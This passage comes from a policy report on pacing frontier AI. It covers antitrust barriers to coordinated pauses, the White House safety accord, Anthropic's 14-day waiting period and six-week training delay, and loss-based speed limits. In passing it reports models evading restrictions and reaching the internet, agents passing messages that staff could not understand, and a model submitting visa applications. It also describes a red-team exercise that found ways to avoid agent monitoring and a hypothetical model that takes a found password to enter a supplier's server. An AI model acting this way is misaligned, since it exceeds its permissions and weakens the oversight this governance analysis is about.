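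The 2023 letter proposed a ceiling, which would have let the companies below it catch up with the leader. Amodei proposes to limit the rate of progress, which would tend to keep the companies in their existing order, with Anthropic at or near the front. His argument in 2026 therefore aligns with his interests, as the arguments of OpenAI's rivals did in 2023. He could still be right, but other companies and the government have good reason to want a say in where the limit is set and to insist that it restrict the leader at least as much as everyone else.

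### Whether evaluators can be independent

Karpf's more practical worry is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of fines. He asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If the industry's funders match that salary, the evaluators depend on them. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

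Some of this is too pessimistic. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and its report embarrassed OpenAI, so evaluators don't have to depend on a company's money. Amodei also wants governments to require companies to give evaluators such access, which would meet the objection about enforcement. Until they do, Karpf and Gyges are right that a company can end that access, and evaluators who know this may hesitate to publish a finding that would lead the company to do so.

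Progress since September has been real but limited. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Deep access clearly lets outsiders find important faults, but this test lasted only three weeks, and Amodei promised evaluators who would stay on.

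### Washington and Beijing

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Altman answered that pacing would be "well worth this cost", and that American competitive pressure shouldn't justify recklessness. A shared slowdown also seems unlikely to bankrupt companies, because none would lose customers to a faster rival, though it would strain those with large debts for chips. But Trump's opposition was a serious practical obstacle, because the second and third steps both need the American government. On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", and ten days later he hosted the companies at the White House.

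Chinese officials read Amodei's plan as a Cold War tactic, and he had given them some reason to, since he wants the United States to stay ahead. The missile treaties he cites are also an awkward precedent, because they worked between two powers that could already destroy each other. A speed limit that both countries observed would preserve an American lead, so China has little reason to agree to one. The narrower agreements are more promising because China, like the United States, doesn't want runaway agents in its networks or biological weapons in the hands of terrorists, and neither country would fall behind by banning them.

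### Stopping altogether, or adapting

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström demands that companies stop altogether. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, slowing down only postpones the disaster by a year or two. Amodei's reply depends on what researchers can achieve in that time, and nobody knows how long the work will take. If companies stop until they meet a safety condition, nobody has to guess how long the stop should last, but it needs far more trust and enforcement than a slowdown. If the stop fails, the least careful developers will be the ones still working. The choice depends mainly on how likely one thinks alignment is to succeed in the extra time a slowdown could provide.

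In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capability. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience protects people from every developer, including those who ignore an agreement. For example, Hugging Face caught its intruders within days because it was watching its servers, regardless of what OpenAI had or hadn't done.

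But defences take time to build. Project Glasswing's partners needed the head start that Anthropic gave them by holding back Mythos. Altman's phrase about giving society time to harden combines delay and resilience. A government short of money or political support could reasonably start with resilience, since that requires no agreement with China.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Even if all the companies wanted to slow down together, American competition law might stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors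 to stop developing and releasing products.

A company arguing that safety makes AI different would face an unfavorable precedent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and action by state attorneys general, who needn't follow federal policy.

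*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a scheme in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, the developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests that the legal risk to companies differs greatly between them.

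| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | An agreement between the developers | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all pause if one fails | Easier to defend, but it still works like a joint restraint |
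| Compulsory | A law that requires the tests and the pause | Largely disappears |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. The legally safest pause that companies could arrange themselves is therefore also the weakest. If the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, only the government can safely impose penalties.

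On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies had agreed six days earlier, on 12 September, to slow down, which they say would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. They cite the employees' statement as an earlier sign of coordination. Huamani reports that they object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

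The case looks weak on the public evidence. Three executives praised an essay, and one of them said the details still needed work, which is far from an agreement about when to train or release anything. But even a weak case can make companies more cautious about what they say to each other.

### Legal cover and the companies' talks

Most of the proposed legal protection is for sharing information. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies a limited antitrust exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reported that senators had tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI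 Security Collaboration*) also backed a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

None of these would clearly allow an agreement to delay training. Felstead sees two ways to allow one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidelines wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The cleaner solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

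Any antitrust exemption has determined opponents. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Senator Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let some of the most powerful companies in history collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. His fear is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use those talks to protect their profits. In November, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or fits within existing law.

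Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and Lehane disclosed in mid-September that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he compared the collaboration to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed creating an industry standards body before Amodei's essay.

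These accounts describe cooperation on safety and standards but no agreed limit on speed. Such cooperation is probably the legally safest place for the companies to start, since courts usually judge standard-setting by the rule of reason. A common standard could also slow development indirectly. If every company had to complete the same eight weeks of tests before using a new model internally, the tests would delay them all by eight weeks. The companies would still need to show that the tests really took that long.

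## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, he and leaders of five other companies signed a safety agreement with President Trump. They promised to check their models more carefully but did not commit to slowing the development of new ones.

The agreement reportedly began with Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a White House state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he pitched the idea at that dinner for China's President Xi and then drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House meeting on 29 September but didn't sign.

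### What the companies signed

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its better-known name uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The text is under 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company on the day Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference.

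webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The signatories begin by declaring that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is true as far as it goes, but it treats safety as something each company can achieve alone, when much of the pressure to cut corners comes from rivals. They then commit to four "layers of controls and audits".

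The accord's base layer is internal controls. Each company has to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording with incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The controls cover training as well as deployment, so the promise isn't limited to releases. OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions during training in May, when no release was at stake.

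An internal team then checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed, since the engineers who built a monitoring system may not notice its blind spots. Next, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. The accord doesn't specify how much access the outsider gets or for how long, so a company could comply with much less than the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

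Public companies in the United States oversee their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. But the law backs this arrangement. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts and allows prison sentences for those who knowingly certify false ones. The act also created a board to inspect the auditors. Investors can read the auditor's opinion, and the auditor judges the accounts against standards that the company didn't write. The AI companies have adopted the structure without any of these safeguards, and their auditors will only have to judge whether the controls operate "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended.

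The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). These meetings are the part of the accord most likely to affect pace if they produce a shared standard that requires long tests, but the companies are not obliged to write one.

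The text ends with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies say they are committed to the steps either way. The word "may" leaves them free to oppose any particular bill. But the sentence could help a legislator who wants compulsory audits, since six companies have said in writing that audits are critical to a safe future.

### What the accord leaves out

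The version signed in September set no deadlines and named no auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the text mentions no consequences for breaking the agreement. The accord also gave no one outside a company the power to block a release. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June didn't either, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

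The accord also doesn't limit the pace of AI development. A company could follow it fully and still train its next model twice as fast. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 six weeks after Amodei signed the accord, which contained no commitment to delay releases. The accord addresses public worry about harm, but not public support for slowing development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

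The accord probably required little change from most signatories. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails don't always work. The gain is larger at the companies that had done the least. xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index in July, so its promise to hire an outside auditor matters more than the same promise from Anthropic, which already worked with outside testers. The accord also calls for independent audits earlier than Illinois, which won't require them until 2028.

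### A made-up finding

Suppose a company is testing a new model three weeks before launch. Without being told to, the model finds a password in a file, logs in to a supplier's server and copies a folder that helps it finish its task.

An alert from a company's monitoring system is the quickest chance to stop a test, and whoever is on call decides whether to do so. The accord requires monitoring but has no rule for responding to an alert. OpenAI wrote its own only after the Hugging Face attack. Without such a rule, a tired engineer can let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

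The following week, the internal team discovers that the test environment had an unintended route to the internet. The team has to make sure that the company fixes this, but the company can close the route in an afternoon, restart the test and keep its launch date. If the team thinks the real problem is the model's behaviour and wants more training to correct it, the team has to persuade the managers in charge of the launch, because the accord doesn't let it overrule them.

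The outside auditor may not look at the case for months, and must then assess whether the controls operated as intended. In a narrow sense they did, because the system raised an alert when it was supposed to. A good auditor would also tell the board committee that the company handles alerts badly. But the auditor can't stop the launch, and the accord doesn't require anyone to inform the supplier, the government or the public.

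Directors have authority over management, so the board could postpone the launch or halt training, but it already had that power before the accord. The company doesn't have to wait for the committee to meet before launching, so if the committee meets every three months, the model may already be on sale by the next meeting. Independence is also harder to guarantee when one person controls most of the votes and can replace the directors, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

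OpenAI went further than this in 2024, when it gave its board's safety committee the authority to delay a launch. Even that authority wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to launch. In the made-up case, the people who can act within minutes work for managers with a launch date to meet, and the directors who could overrule those managers hear about the problem late. One more sentence in the accord would have changed that by barring further tests or a release until the committee had cleared such a finding.

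### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A promise can create an obligation that no court enforces, since breaking it wrongs the people who relied on it and loses their trust. But losing trust deters a company only if somebody finds out. Outsiders might not be able to tell that a company had fallen well short, because the accord doesn't define "robust" controls and lets auditors report in private.

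The same secrecy limits what the accord can do about racing. In the Stag Hunt, companies are cautious only if they trust their rivals to be cautious too. Published audits could build that trust, but a private audit reassures only the company that paid for it.

The promise could still gain some legal force. If a company includes the four layers in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, ignoring them would break state law. Directors also risk being sued by shareholders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board committee that received an auditor's warning and did nothing would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem.

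The government also has powers that the accord doesn't mention. In June it used export controls against Fable 5 with a few hours' notice, and a company that openly ignored the accord might fear similar treatment. Such enforcement depends on the administration's goodwill, which a company can win or lose for reasons unrelated to safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation is a reason to prefer a rule that someone other than the administration enforces, though it doesn't show that OpenAI gets special treatment.

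### A start, or the whole policy

Trump compared the accord to a constitution. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Sacks had earlier dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves, and the job wasn't done by that standard because no company had agreed to pace anything.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he also said "we can win safely", which sounds closer to Huang's position than to Amodei's own essay. He had asked for compulsory evaluators and limits on pace, but got voluntary auditors. Signing was still reasonable for him, because the accord commits his rivals to some outside scrutiny and leaves him free to ask Congress for more.

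Whether the accord leads to anything further depends largely on the administration, which has shown little interest in a next step. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." That summary is harsh, since the companies agreed to let outsiders check their controls, but it accurately describes the accord's position on speed.

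### From signing to the first deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's new AI task force, had to deal with an incident before its first official meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the task force's first "action". The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This warning added an expectation of prompt notification, which the accord lacks because its four layers keep reports inside the company.

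On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess several risks, including "model control and accountability". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and he and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Another member, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting.

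On 3 December, task force officials met representatives of all six companies, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, which it owns. They agreed on the accord's first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment by each company | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, since a company can rename an existing team |
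| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement appears, and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting, though it promised only to "aim" for one |

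The dates make the accord easier to monitor, but they don't change its legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

The dates are the same for every company, and reports of the December meeting give little sign of each company's progress. The Reuters account, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, doesn't name an auditor hired by any of the six or mention a board committee that has already reviewed compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because METR has already examined models or monitoring at both, but those examinations were separate from the accord, and neither company has to treat METR as its auditor.

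The order of the deadlines is also a problem. Each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards the auditor will apply are due. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, when there may be little record of how they work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the directors could hold their first review without an audit to read.

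## Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its first limits on its own pace. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay.

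Anthropic's six-week delay applies to the start of training, so it will affect customers only some time after January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes it as a delay to a release.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is also setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing some outside software with its own.

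Anthropic is also moving staff from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei presents these steps as a voluntary start on a law he wants Congress to pass. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The last column of the table shows the closest step Anthropic has taken on its own.

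| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outsiders they license, and a government power to block releases, training and internal use | Paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which pushed back some launches |
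| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders who check safety practices | Admitted evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve later ones, which an agency could lengthen | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
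| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic made a similar complaint when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research.

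States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, though he calls Anthropic's own safety standard "still woefully inadequate".

### How the wait interrupts the loop

A waiting period slows recursive self-improvement by requiring a minimum time between finishing a model and using it in research on the next one. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating out of control.

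The wait also gives researchers time to study a model before it contributes to its successor. Two weeks would be much longer than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview got in February, but it may still be too short to find some problems, such as the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff failed to understand for weeks.

During the 14 days, people and older models can continue capability research, and staff can use the new model for safety and security work, according to Parekh. As worded, the promise also doesn't prohibit Anthropic from selling the new model to customers during the wait.

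### Who could verify it

To verify the waiting period, outsiders would need to know which models count as advancing the frontier, when training ended and what staff did with the model afterwards. Anthropic currently decides the first two. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, so a company could use a nearly finished one in research before the official waiting period began.

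annawang (2026) suggested a way to prevent this earlier in November, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

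A hash would fix the date and identify the weights, but it can't show an auditor what staff used them for. The evaluators now inside Anthropic could check this if the company gave them records of how its staff use the model. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic is cleaning its reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, but better environments may also make a model more capable.

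### What 14 days amounts to

If frontier models come three months apart, a 14-day wait covers about 15% of each cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days covers two thirds or more. Anthropic's major announcements in 2026 were closer together than that on average: Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

| Time between models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
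|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (91 days) | 15% | 66% | 99% |
| April to June (63 days) | 22% | 95% | 143% |
| June to September (105 days) | 13% | 57% | 86% |
| September to November (48 days) | 29% | 125% | 188% |
| Anthropic's average (72 days) | 19% | 83% | 125% |

These dates only roughly indicate when training ended, and Anthropic might not count Opus 5.5 as advancing the frontier. But Mythos 5.1 also came out in September, so using it instead would leave the average unchanged. A 90-day wait would be longer than that average cycle. Each model would still be in its waiting period when Anthropic finished the next one, so capability research would always depend on an older generation.

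The real slowdown is much smaller than these percentages suggest, because research continues during the wait. Suppose research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. During a wait of w days, the company does research with the old model that would take w/r days with the new one, so it loses w(1 − 1/r) days. If the new model makes research 20% faster (r = 1.2), the company loses 2.3 days from a 14-day wait, 10 from a 60-day wait and 15 from a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the losses are 7, 30 and 45 days. The wait therefore slows progress only a little when models improve gradually, but much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when Amodei most wants to slow progress.

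METR estimates that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about 6.6 days of progress if it went 14 days without any AI. The new rule takes away only the newest model, so its current effect should be smaller.

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates for waits repeated with each new model. A 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

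These estimates come from one model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. But for a 60-day wait to gain even one year, the true figure would have to be nearly three times the 126-day estimate. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

The postponed training run does even less on this measure. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Both could be right, since Amodei probably means the delay to Anthropic's next model, while Lifland is estimating the delay to dangerous AI, which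 would arrive later.

### Far too little, or a dangerous precedent

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. He assumes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits, so six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car.

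His assumption about progress is generous to Anthropic, as the formula above shows. He also objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. That follows if the danger is as great as he believes. Someone who thinks Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes disaster less likely would worry more about what the company loses by stopping alone.

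Critics of the industry disagree about this too. One side argues that OpenAI and Anthropic should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in an essay, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote replies defending it. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

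In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that stopping would be reckless because rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment. A pause would frighten investors, and the money would be hard to bring back. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This argument against a general pause in AI applies only weakly to a six-week delay by one company that keeps doing research.

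The objection about China is also weaker here. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up about 12% to 23% of it. If only Anthropic delays, OpenAI and Google can maintain the lead, and most of the loss falls on Anthropic.

### Investors and rivals

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83. At the least, the delay did not cause the sell-off that executives might fear from slowing down.

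It's much less clear that investors were rewarding caution. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown, but they could have made its technology look more valuable. Investors may also have expected Amodei's proposed rules to burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic itself.

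*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and Brockman proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz adds that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI has therefore made a comparable sacrifice, but in response to a failure.

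In the first days after the announcement, there were no reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta had adopted a waiting period. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap only a day before Amodei's essay. A few days is too short to judge whether other companies will follow Anthropic's example. A 14-day wait would be an easy first step for them, because by the estimates above it delays a company's research by only a few days per model.

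### What the delay cost, and other reasons for it

The training delay sets Anthropic back more than the waiting period does. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Moving more than 100 people away from building models could slow Anthropic even more in the long run if they don't return when training starts.

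Anthropic might have done some of this anyway. It needs to protect its models, which are its most valuable property, from theft, and weak classifiers could have led to another government ban. Companies also rarely announce when a training run is due to start, so outsiders can't tell how much time Anthropic would have lost to ordinary technical problems.

Anthropic also had reasons to look careful in November. Democrats had just won Congress, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

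Anthropic's own policy may have been a further reason for the delay. Constantin writes that weeks before the essay, the company said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, although in its 9 November assessment it had found that Mythos 5.2 fell short. If Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed, its remaining promises to delay could apply, and the six-week delay would look less voluntary. Amodei describes it as a voluntary attempt to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety".

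Outsiders will learn more in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training. It has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, but it will make that judgment itself, and a rival may have released a better model by then.

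## Measuring the pace and setting a common limit

Anthropic set its November limits in days and weeks. Anyone can check whether a company has waited six weeks, but the wait doesn't limit how capable its next model can be. If several companies promised to develop AI half as fast, they would first have to agree on what to halve, or each could choose the measure that suited it. They would also need to see one another's figures to tell whether their rivals were slowing down.

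In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that companies had rarely shared, and they publicly disagreed about how to use them.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers test it on text it didn't see in training. The loss is the average of −ln p over that text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A perplexity of 2, for example, means the same average uncertainty as a coin toss. If loss falls from 1.8 to 1.7, perplexity falls from about 6.05 to 5.47.

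A model's perplexity depends on the test text, since some text is easier to predict, and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose −ln p adds up to 200 over a short passage. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 125 tokens, the loss is 1.6 and the perplexity is 4.95. If another company's tokenizer cuts it into 160, an equally good model has a loss of 1.25 and a perplexity of 3.49.

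*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Each company also tests on its own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

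The problem looks solvable. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token removes most of the tokenizer's effect. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily put together a single test set for all companies.

### OpenAI's proposal

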